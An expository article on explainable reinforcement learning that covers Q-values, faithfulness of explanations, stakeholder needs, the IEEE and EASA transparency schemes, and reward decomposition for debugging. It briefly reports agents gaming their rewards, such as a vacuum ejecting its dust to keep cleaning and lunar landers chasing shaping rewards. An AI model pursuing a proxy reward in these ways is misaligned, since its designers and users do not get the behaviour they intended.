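# What Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Agents Are For, and How the Purpose Shapes Their Content

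## Reinforcement learning agents and what can be explained about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system, or agent, observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical score, and repeats this until its choices earn a high total. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) lists games, robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among the applications. Agents also learn unwanted behaviours. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites robotaxis that learned to brake needlessly hard near cyclists, and a chatbot, optimised with human feedback, that declared its love to a journalist.

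Most modern reinforcement learning agents store what they learn in a neural network, and nobody can read an agent's reasons off the network's parameters. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research on making the behaviour of such agents understandable to people. People need explanations for different purposes. A developer wants to find a fault, and whoever approves the agent for release wants to know whether it is fit for the job. Operators have to supervise the agent, other people work beside it, and after an accident somebody has to answer for the harm. What can be explained to any of them depends on how reinforcement learning works.

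### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

The usual vocabulary comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* separates the agent from its environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a single number, called the reward, and a new state. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may specify one action for each state or give each action a probability.

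Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, and a number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ (gamma), sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return if the agent takes that action there and then follows its policy.

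One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its reward is 1 for each can, 0 for a trip to its charger, and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. In a simplified case with invented can counts, the charge is low, three steps remain, and γ is 0.9. If the robot searches now, it finds one can, then its battery dies, and after the rescue it finds two more cans. If it recharges now, it finds nothing on this step and two cans on each of the next two.

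| Action now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | +1 | −3 | +2 | 1 − 2.70 + 1.62 = −0.08 |
| Recharge | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 + 1.80 + 1.62 = 3.42 |

This case is deterministic, so the totals are the Q-values of the two actions. Recharging gives up a can now, but its total is 3.5 points higher. A myopic robot would search, because searching earns 1 immediately and recharging earns 0. The robot prefers searching when the discount factor is below 0.2 and recharging when it is above. Its choice therefore depends partly on a setting that its developer picked before training and that no sensor reading contains.

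### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

Many early advances in explainable AI concerned classifiers, which assign an input to a category, such as a scan to "healthy" or "diseased". *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) connects this emphasis with a research programme of DARPA, the United States defence research agency, and with the kinds of system the programme favoured. A classifier makes a single decision about each scan, and that decision doesn't affect the next scan, so a list of the image regions that influenced the decision explains much of it.

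Researchers also apply the same technique to agents' policies. As Baier and colleagues point out, the result may reveal which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. For the can-collecting robot, the technique would pick out the battery reading, which is accurate but not much help. The robot recharges to avoid a rescue two steps later. Because it recharges, the rescue never happens, so an observer who went through the whole recording would not find the event that explains the choice.

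A classifier learns from examples labeled with the right answer, so anyone can check its output against the label. A reinforcement learning agent has no such labels and learns only from rewards, which may come long after the actions that earned them. Learning passes the credit back to earlier steps, so an important action may carry no positive reward of its own, as *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. For a robot with a low battery, for example, recharging is important but earns zero reward. To call an action a mistake, a person has to estimate what the alternatives would have brought, which depends on everything the agent would have done afterwards.

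The learning process throws away much of what a person would want to know. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that agents discard the qualitative features of their training. The agent keeps the figure 3.42 but no record of the cans and dead batteries that produced it.

A classifier's labels define what it is supposed to do, but an agent gets its goal only through the reward function, which may poorly express what its designer meant. The textbook's example is a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so it can keep cleaning. Such a machine carries out its reward function well, so an explanation consisting only of "this action earns the most reward" would be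 true but would miss the fault.

### What an explanation can be about

Suppose the robot turns back to its charger with cans in plain view, and someone asks why. One kind of answer names the features of the state that drove the action, in this case the battery reading and not the position of the cans. Another kind gives the expected outcomes. The Q-value of searching, −0.08, is the sum of 2.62 from cans and −2.70 from the rescue, and most people would understand the robot's choice immediately from this breakdown. This answer is counterfactual, meaning that it states what would have happened had the state or the action been different.

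The question may also be about the goal, and the answer must then describe the reward function or the objective that the agent actually learned to pursue. A question about what the robot does on low charge, anywhere in the building and at any hour, concerns the whole policy, while a question about how it came to be so cautious concerns its training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes methods for finding the training experiences whose removal would most change the agent's Q-values. A user can then judge whether the agent had enough data to learn the desired behaviour, and what kind of data it lacked.

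Researchers have studied these objects very unevenly. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and counted 192 papers on whole policies and 105 on single actions, but only 17 on learning, 11 on trajectories (the run of states and actions in one episode) and 3 on objectives. The last figure probably understates interest in objectives, because only one of the three surveys had a category for them. Work that explains an action by its expected rewards appears in other categories.

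Rachum and colleagues also argue that none of the five categories covers an agent's habits. They imagine a music service with millions of songs that answers 10 per cent of all requests with "The Final Countdown". The habit needs explaining, but no single action does, because the song is a defensible choice each time. The policy as a whole is too broad a target, since it covers everything the service does well. They propose to define a behaviour, such as this habit, as any function that assigns a policy a number, higher when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly, so that a user can ask why the number is high. They have not built a method that answers this question, but they describe how three existing methods could be adapted to it.

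### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one decision in one state, while a global explanation covers how the agent behaves across many states. The battery reading and the split Q-value are local explanations of the robot's turn for home. A rule such as "below a fifth of full charge, it always goes back" would be a global one.

Local and global explanations each have a weakness. Agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a reader could go through hundreds of local explanations and still might not grasp the larger plan, as Gyevnar and Towers (2025) observe in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. A global explanation is short only because it leaves things out, and it may leave out the case somebody needs. Gyevnar and Towers, who divide the uses of explanation into debugging and teaming, also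 describe a scale in between, the sub-goal that the agent pursues over its next few actions. They know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) reports a study in which users tended to prefer explanations of a policy to explanations of a single action, but this preference doesn't show which kind helps them more.

### Readable policies, later explanations and faithfulness

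A developer can make the policy itself readable, for instance by training a decision tree, a set of rules or a short program instead of a neural network. Researchers call such a policy intrinsically interpretable. Otherwise, the developer keeps the neural network and produces a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made after training.

The simplest readable policy is a table of Q-values. A reader who sees the values 3.42 and −0.08 learns that recharging is better and by how much, but nothing about cans or rescues. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) therefore seems to overstate what such a table explains when it says that a user can understand from it why the agent prefers an action, provided that states and actions are few. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* is more accurate in holding that the agent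 has a ranking of actions but no record of the reasons for it. Size also limits how easily a policy can be read. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a decision tree for a Mario game that earned more reward as it grew deeper, but the path to each decision became longer and harder to follow.

Post-hoc explanations avoid that drawback, but they may not be faithful, meaning that they may not accurately reflect what produced the agent's behaviour. A common post-hoc technique trains a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy, and presents the surrogate as the explanation. Milani and colleagues grant that surrogates can achieve reasonable performance and fidelity, their term for how closely the explanation matches the agent's output, but add that a surrogate only approximates the original policy.

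A surrogate can also agree closely with the robot for the wrong reason. Suppose that in every recorded episode the robot was near its charger whenever its battery was low. A surrogate that used only the distance to the charger could then match the robot on every recorded step, but it would fail the first time the battery ran low at the far end of the building. Milani and colleagues describe this risk more generally, noting that an imitator learns only from the states in its examples and may not cope with new ones.

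The same worry is greater for explanations in fluent language. Some systems learn to produce them from examples that people wrote to go with an agent's actions. Milani and colleagues caution that the results may be plausible without being valid, which creates unfounded trust. Human ratings do not remove the danger. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying heavily on them shifts attention towards persuasiveness, because people tend to favour simple explanations.

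*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that researchers should develop readable policies instead of relying on post-hoc explanations, because experience with classifiers shows that such explanations are often incorrect or incomplete. It also acknowledges that it could point to no general method that made deep reinforcement learning both transparent and high-performing. In practice, the choice for a complex task has often been between a readable agent that performs somewhat worse and a strong agent whose explanation may be wrong.

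### The size and shape of the field

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify this work. Milani and colleagues group methods by whether they explain the immediate context of an action, the influence of training and the task, or long-term behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups them by component: agent model, reward, state and task. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes what an explanation contains from how it is presented to the user, such as in words or pictures.

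*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) is the broadest review, covering more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Saulières also asks "what" and "how", but with different meanings. "What" is the thing a method explains, and "how" is the way it produces the explanation.

| What the method explains | How it does so (number of works) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Interpretable policy (88); human-readable model of the task (49); summary of the policy (29); visual analysis (10) | 176 |
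| One action | Importance of state features (54); expected outcomes (31); a few works use both | 90 |
| A sequence of actions | Comparison with a counterfactual sequence (6); most important elements (4); human-readable model of the task (3) | 13 |

Policy-level work does lead, but its lead is somewhat inflated. Saulières counts a decision tree as an explanation of the policy, even though a reader can also use it to explain single actions. The total also includes about 30 works whose main aim was something other than explanation, such as better performance. Without them, policy-level work would still be well ahead.

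Only 13 works address sequences, which is surprising because acting in sequence is what distinguishes an agent from a classifier. Saulières suspects the influence of classifier research, where nearly every method explains either one decision or the whole model. Testing is also limited. Of the 238 papers squarely within XRL, 55 compared their explanations with those of another XRL method, and 55 ran a user study.

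## How the purpose of an explanation decides its content

People who ask for an explanation usually have a decision to make, and most facts about the agent are irrelevant to it. A useful explanation gives the relevant facts, limited to what the person has time to take in. A developer can spend a week studying one odd action, while an operator may have two seconds to override it. A method that produces other content is of little help, even if it produces that content very well.

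### Selective, contrastive and social

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have found about how people explain things to each other. These explanations are selective. Any event has many causes, and people mention one or two, often the abnormal or deliberate ones. Explanations are also contrastive. Someone who asks why something happened normally wants to know why it happened instead of some alternative, which Miller calls the foil. Finally, explanations are social. They are a kind of conversation, in which the explainer chooses what to say based on what the listener seems to know already.

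An example from Gyevnar and Towers shows how strongly an explanation's content depends on the foil. In a small grid-based world of trees, rocks, water and bridges, farmers grow crops, skeletons try to kill everyone, and soldiers protect the farmers and fight the skeletons. A reinforcement learning agent controls one of the soldiers. One skeleton is close to the soldier, another is threatening a villager in the north-east, and the soldier moves north towards the nearest bridge.

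The right answer to why the agent moved north depends on the foil, which is the alternative the person has in mind. If the foil is attacking the nearby skeleton, the answer concerns the agent's goal, because protecting the villager counts for more than a kill. If the foil is going to a bridge further away, the answer is distance. Both answers are true, but a person who wanted one gets almost nothing from the other. People seldom state their foil, and the best way to guess it is often to know what they have to decide.

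### One move, four explanations

Suppose four people ask about the soldier's move, one of them because the villager later died. They might need the following explanations, which include some invented details.

| Who asks | What they must decide | Time available | What they need to be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to change the reward function or the training | Hours or days | Moving north had a higher Q-value than attacking, mainly because the agent expected to lose the villager if it stayed to fight. With the villager three tiles nearer, it attacks the nearby skeleton instead. |
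| Supervisor | Whether to override the soldier | Seconds | The soldier is leaving the nearby skeleton in order to defend the villager. It should arrive in time, but it rarely met two skeletons at once in training. |
| Teammate controlling the villager | Where to move, and whether to keep farming | The moment before the soldier moves | The soldier is about to cross the bridge, because a skeleton is coming from the south. |
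| Accident investigator | What caused the death, and what would prevent another | Weeks or months | At each step, this is what the soldier observed, what it did, how it valued the alternatives, and which messages and commands passed between it and the people involved. |

The counterfactual is the most informative part for the developer. A soldier that had only learned to run away from the nearest skeleton, or to head for bridges, might also have gone north, but it would probably still go north with the villager three tiles nearer. The soldier in the example instead has time to attack. Gyevnar and Towers point out that moving the villager also makes the eastern skeleton turn north-west, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the villager's distance. A careful developer would run another test in which the skeleton keeps to its original path.

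None of this would help the supervisor, because they cannot rewrite a reward function while the soldier is walking to the bridge. The supervisor needs to know whether the move serves the right goal and whether the agent's training covered this situation.

The teammate doesn't need to know whether the move is good, but has to learn about it early enough to adapt. In the example, the human villager responds by coming closer and explains that this lets the soldier attack the nearest skeletons while the farming continues. The human and the agent therefore explain their actions to each other, whereas a developer only receives explanations from the agent.

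The investigator needs the most detail, and most of it must be recorded before anyone knows there will be an investigation. If the developer has retrained the soldier since the accident, explanations drawn from the current policy will describe a different agent's decisions.

### Debugging and teaming

Gyevnar and Towers divide uses like these into debugging and teaming. Developers and researchers debug an agent before deployment, to confirm that it behaves as expected and obeys laws and regulations, and after deployment, to investigate faults. Teaming happens during deployment, when people or other agents use explanations for coordination, trust or accountability. It includes oversight, where people watch or instruct the agent; support, where the agent helps with a person's task; and cooperation, where the person and the agent act in the same environment.

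The division makes practical sense because an analyst can stop the agent, replay a situation and change one thing at a time before release or after a fault, but not during operation. People using the agent during operation also have to divide their attention between the explanation and their work.

However, debugging in this sense is broad enough to include validation, which means gathering evidence that an agent is fit for its intended use. A developer repairing an agent wants to know what caused a particular bad move, while someone deciding whether to approve the agent wants to know how often such moves occur in the conditions where it will work, and may not care about the cause.

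Accountability is harder to fit into this division. Gyevnar and Towers assign it to the period when the agent is operating, and a supervisor may have to justify an override on the spot. But people mostly have to answer for harm after it has happened, with the agent out of service. Fault investigation happens at the same stage, but accountability requires different facts. An engineer who discovers that the reward for protecting villagers was too low has found the fault. A court would also ask who chose that number, who approved it, and whether the supervisor had a fair chance to step in, none of which would appear in even a perfect explanation of the policy.

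### Actionability and how to measure it

Whatever its purpose, an explanation fails to serve a decision if it doesn't change what its recipient does. Gyevnar and Towers call this property actionability, which they define as "the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour", and argue that researchers should measure it by what people do. In many studies, researchers instead ask users how well they understood an explanation or how much they liked it, then declare it a success without testing it on the people and the problem it was meant for. Users' answers can also vary with the wording of the questions and with who takes part.

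Their alternative is a set of tasks that an experimenter can score. For debugging, a participant sees a situation and an explanation, then predicts whether the soldier will move north, south, east or west, or attack. Another task is to pick the agent's goal from a list of options such as protecting the villager, killing only skeletons, or dying as soon as possible. The researchers train a separate agent on a reward function for each goal, so that one answer is definitely correct. Participants can also look for a change to the situation that would make the agent act differently. For teaming, the researchers would record the team's score and count conflicts between members, such as two attempting the same job or blocking each other's way. Time taken is another measure for both uses, though a noisy one.

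Each task also limits what the explanation may contain. In a test of next-action prediction, the explanation cannot name the next action, because participants could just read it off. But the teammate playing the villager needs to know the next action, so the best explanation for them could not be used in the most obvious test for debugging. Gyevnar and Towers recognise this limitation and note similar ones for tests of goals and counterfactuals. A researcher who picks a measure because it is easy to run therefore also decides part of the explanation's content.

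These tasks also differ from debugging, which means finding and repairing the cause of unwanted behaviour. A developer could predict every one of the soldier's moves and still not know which part of the training to change, though prediction is probably necessary for some repairs.

The definition of actionability also has a weakness, since it includes changes for the worse. For example, a fluent but false explanation could persuade a supervisor to switch off a sound agent. The proposed tasks largely address this problem because they score people against a correct answer or a team result. Gyevnar and Towers would also keep asking participants how confident they are, so that researchers can compare confidence with accuracy. People who are confident and wrong may be worse off than people who received no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend that every study include a group without an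 explanation, as a baseline for checking whether participants are close to guessing or biased in certain cases.

### The IEEE's levels of transparency

Engineers and regulators have made their own lists of who needs to be told what. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association. The IEEE has since adopted the standard as IEEE 7001-2021.

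The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information to a stakeholder from an autonomous system or its designers. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction "meaningful to the stakeholder". Explainability, a part of transparency, is the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". A manual or a record of a design decision can count as much as anything the system produces, because the information may come from the designers.

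The draft recognises five stakeholder groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own transparency scale, from 0 for none up to a maximum of 5. Winfield and colleagues give these shortened versions of two of the scales for robots.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
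| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
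| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels build on each other, but a designer can offer users level 2 instead of level 1. Bystanders should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine and, at the next level, what data it collects about them. Certifiers receive documents on how the maker verified and validated the system, and at higher levels may receive source code and details of where the training data came from. Lawyers also receive evidence about the company, such as an ethical risk assessment and the audit trail of its procedures.

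A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so compliance alone means little. The draft leaves designers to decide which levels a product needs, guided by an assessment of its ethical risks. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional company that wants to sell a robot vacuum cleaner to hospitals. The company chooses level 3 for accident investigators and decides against logging the reasons for the robot's decisions because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

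A reinforcement learning agent does learn, so its makers cannot use this excuse, but they would find Level 4 hard to reach. A log can store the soldier's Q-values, but these only rank the actions. A program could instead generate a reason after each decision and log that, though this could fill the record with unfaithful explanations. The working group had a similar argument about whether to require plain data or data with an interpretation attached, since an interpretation generated by the system could introduce new errors.

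Winfield and colleagues also acknowledge that the drafters sometimes could not foresee what people would want transparency for, even within one stakeholder group. Without a known purpose, the drafters found it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. A user deciding whether to trust a care robot needs different facts from a user who wants to complain about it, even though both belong to the same group.

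### The aviation agency's two kinds of explainability

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also starts from people's roles but uses far fewer categories. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, from March 2024, guides companies that will seek approval for such systems. It defines explainability as the capability to give a person "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The IEEE draft's definition omits timing, which can matter most in a cockpit.

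EASA names four groups who need explanations and divides explainability into two kinds to serve them. Developers, certifiers and those who analyse afterwards what a system did, such as maintenance staff and safety investigators, all want a very detailed view of its inner workings, so they share "development and post-ops" explainability. The fourth group, people who work with the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, gets "operational" explainability, which should help them anticipate the system, understand its actions and trust it.

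The guidance covers operational explanations in more detail than the IEEE draft does. An explanation might state the system's goal, the circumstances it took into account, the trade-off it made between, say, cost and risk, and the source of its data. How much of this to include depends on the pilot's experience, the pressure of the situation and the pilot's existing trust in the system. If a system can lower the undercarriage, the crew should know before it does so, because this affects the aircraft's performance. Some explanation can happen even earlier, in training. Pilots who have learned how a system works can often work out the reason for an action themselves, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

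EASA is less clear about emergencies. It asks for concise explanations when time is critical, but says elsewhere that real-time explanations have no benefit in those situations. The two passages are compatible if the crew gets a short statement of what the system is doing and the reasons later, but EASA leaves designers to work that out.

The amount of operational explanation also depends on who is in charge. A system that only improves a pilot's view of surrounding traffic has to meet just the existing rules for cockpit design. One that proposes a diversion has to give reasons, because the pilot must judge the proposal. A fully autonomous system has no human operator, so it needs no operational explanation, but EASA expects it to still need development and post-ops explainability.

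After an accident, the recorded data should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs, spot unexpected behaviour, and identify when communication or cooperation with the crew got worse. EASA limits this requirement to official safety investigations, which aim to prevent further accidents rather than assign individual responsibility, and does not extend it to judicial inquiries. The schemes therefore differ most in how they treat the people who apportion blame.

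| Who asks | Gyevnar and Towers | Draft IEEE standard | EASA, Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Debugging | No group | Development and post-ops |
| Certifier | Debugging | Safety certification agencies | Development and post-ops |
| Operator or teammate | Teaming | Users | Operational |
| Bystander | No group | General public and bystanders | No group |
| Accident investigator | Debugging | Accident investigators | Development and post-ops |
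| Lawyer or expert witness | Teaming, as accountability | Lawyers and expert witnesses | No group |

The IEEE draft has no group for developers because it treats them as the people who apply the standard rather than as its beneficiaries. It therefore offers little guidance on what a debugging explanation should contain. Its approach to accountability seems better, because it puts lawyers and accident investigators in separate groups while recognising that lawyers need to interpret the investigators' findings.

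Issue 02 was not written for reinforcement learning. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed an Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, with comments open until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that it keeps the split between operational and development explainability. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as a proposal. EASA had also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act.

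### Teaching people what an agent has learned

None of these schemes includes people who just want to learn from the agent, which is a reasonable goal when the agent is better at the task than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess without human examples.

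AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that the program preferred with inferior ones that it had also considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that set them apart. Write z⁺ for the activity at some step of the preferred line, z⁻ for the activity at the same step of an inferior line, and v for the direction. Where the plan is to bring something about, v has to satisfy

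v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step they compared. Where the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many directions may pass, so the method chooses the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries of v at zero. Schut and colleagues call such a direction a concept. Other positions that satisfy the same inequalities serve as examples of it.

This procedure produces many concepts that are useless for teaching, because they apply to only one position or because every strong player already knows them. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the concepts for teachability and novelty.

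To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's example positions. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers trained the earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. It improved considerably more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the gain did not come merely from learning from a stronger program.

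Novelty began with the choice of material, since the search used only positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept out of the patterns of network activity in grandmasters' games, and again out of the patterns in AlphaZero's own games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The filter kept a concept only if this number stayed positive regardless of how many patterns were used, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. It is a sensible proxy, but grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely get to use, and a sample of their games could miss these.

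Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The explanation consisted only of worked examples, with no names or descriptions of the concepts. Chess players often train this way anyway.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
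|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct solutions out of 52 to 24 out of 51, counting a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop to the same square, but first sent it further forward to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences. This weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but combining it with this queen trade was surprising.

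The grandmasters seem to have learned something, but it is less certain that they learned these particular concepts. The study had no comparison group that studied other positions, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's answers may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

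Teaching differs from the support that Gyevnar and Towers include in teaming. One of their examples is an experiment in which people used an agent's explanations to solve chess puzzles. Such help can stay available for as long as the person needs it, but a teacher has to remove it before testing the pupil.

The two purposes also differ in how faithful an explanation must be. The teachability filter tests whether a concept's examples improve another player, not whether the concept led AlphaZero to its move. A grandmaster can benefit from studying a concept even if it played no part in AlphaZero's choice, but a developer who relied on that concept to repair the program would be working on the wrong part of it.

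## Finding the cause of a fault

A developer whose agent misbehaves usually starts with a symptom that several faults can produce. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a test world in which an agent walks around a six-by-six grid. A large treasure earns 10 points, a small one earns 1 and a pit deducts 5. If the agent stays near the small treasures and never crosses the grid to a large one, four of the faults the paper lists could be responsible.

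| Fault | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | Training caps each reward, so both treasures count the same | Remove the cap or rescale the rewards |
| Reward imbalance | The large treasure earns 1.5 points instead of 10 | Restore the 10 points |
| Short-sighted discounting | The discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99 | Raise it and retrain |
| Badly chosen penalty | Every step costs points, so it pays to stay near a small treasure | Remove the penalty |

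An explanation might be that the agent prefers the nearby small treasure to the distant large one, which is true under all four faults. Making the large treasure worth ten times as much would fix the reward imbalance but not the clipping, because the cap also applies to the new reward. If the fault is a discount factor of 0.3, the change would help only a little. Before the change, the agent would walk at most one step further for the large treasure, since 10 × 0.3 is more than 1 but 10 × 0.3² is less. After it, the agent would walk up to three steps further.

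Some faults lie outside the agent. Rachum and colleagues also describe an example in which a data centre's cooling system has a sensor that reads 5°C too high. An explanation that the agent increased the cooling because the temperature reading was high would be faithful, but it wouldn't tell the developer that the sensor was wrong. If the developer responds by making the agent less sensitive to heat, the servers may overheat once somebody replaces the sensor. In another version, an agent trained on summer weather has to work in winter, and the code contains no error.

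To choose a repair, the developer needs information that would look different under each of the possible causes.

### Splitting the Q-value by type of reward

Many reward functions are sums of several types of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward combined more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. Reward decomposition keeps a separate value for each type, c, just as the can-collecting robot's Q-value split into cans and rescues:

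Q(s, a) = the sum of Q_c(s, a) over all types c

Each Q_c is a Q-value that counts only rewards of type c. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, the method subtracts the second action's Q_c from the first's for each reward type. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the result a reward difference explanation.

In the earlier example, the soldier moved north to defend the villager instead of attacking the nearby skeleton. Suppose its reward has three types, with these invented values:

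| | Protection | Killing | Health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move north | 6 | 1 | −2 | 5 |
| Attack | 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Difference | +5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |

The totals show only a slight preference for moving north. The differences show that this preference results from a large gain in protection, partly offset by a fairly large loss in kills.

With ten types of reward, the full list would be hard to take in. The minimal sufficient explanation shortens it by keeping only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. For the soldier, the disadvantages add up to 3 + 1 = 4. The method adds advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds 4. Protection alone is enough, because its advantage is 5.

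The method then finds the disadvantages that make every advantage in this set necessary. It adds up all the advantages in the set except the smallest, then picks the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds this sum, taking larger ones first. Here the set has only one advantage, so the sum is 0 and the loss in kills alone exceeds it. The explanation is therefore that the soldier goes north for protection and gives up a kill to do so, with no mention of health.

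How much this shortens the list depends on how the designer divided up the reward. Suppose protection were split into +3 for the villager and +2 for the crops. Neither outweighs 4 alone, so the explanation has to include both. Without the crops, the sum is 3. The loss in kills equals that but doesn't exceed it, so the explanation has to include health again too. It now has four parts instead of two, although the soldier behaves exactly the same.

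Someone also has to divide the reward into types. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model does this by rewriting the reward function's code to return each type separately. A developer can at least check that the parts still add up to the original reward.

### What the split can and cannot separate

Suppose the soldier instead abandons the villager to attack the nearby skeleton. If the value for killing is surprisingly high, the developer has good reason to check the reward for kills. A low value for protection is more ambiguous, since the developer may have set the reward for protection too low, or the discount factor may have shrunk the value because the villager is many steps away.

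A developer can distinguish these two causes by splitting the Q-value by future time step instead, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) proposes. This split shows when the agent expects each part of its reward. Short-sighted discounting would make the values drop sharply after the first few steps, whereas too low a reward for protection would make them small even when the villager was close.

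Neither split directly reveals a faulty sensor, because the agent calculates all its values from the false reading. For each type of reward, the developer can compare the amount the agent predicted with the amount it received. A persistent gap suggests that the agent's predictions are no longer accurate. A changed environment would produce a similar gap, so the developer would still need something like a second thermometer to tell whether the sensor or the environment was the cause.

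The component values can also be wrong. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, trains each component as if the agent will go on to pursue that type of reward alone:

target for Q_c = r_c + γ × the highest Q_c available in the next state

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the action with the highest total value in the next state, a⁺, for every component:

target for Q_c = r_c + γ × Q_c(next state, a⁺)

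They proved that this rule reaches the correct component values when the agent stores them in a table and training meets the standard conditions. They also tested a neural-network version in a grid world small enough for them to calculate the true values. Its error fell to nearly zero, while the older method's error remained large.

In that grid world, the agent trained with the older method stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its component values showed that this was because collecting the treasure would end the episode, while for any other action the treasure component still included the reward for the treasure and the gold component included the reward for a trip to some gold bars. No single route would have earned the total of the two. The values were faithful in that they drove the agent's choice, but a developer who read them as a forecast would have been badly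 misled.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found other problems in agents trained to land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. Two of the agents landed safely and consistently, but almost entirely to earn shaping rewards, the extra rewards that designers add to guide learning. Near the landing pad, speed and distance from the pad dominated the explanation, and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. A developer would want to know this, because an agent that pursues shaping rewards might not always land safely.

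In the agent trained with the older method, some components had large positive values for rewards that could only be negative. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network. It had pushed some values slightly above zero early in training, and later updates had amplified the error. The researchers would probably have missed the error if they had seen only the total of the components.

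These case studies show that experts can find real faults this way. But the experts had invented the method and were examining their own agents, so the studies provide little evidence about how often the method would help anyone else.

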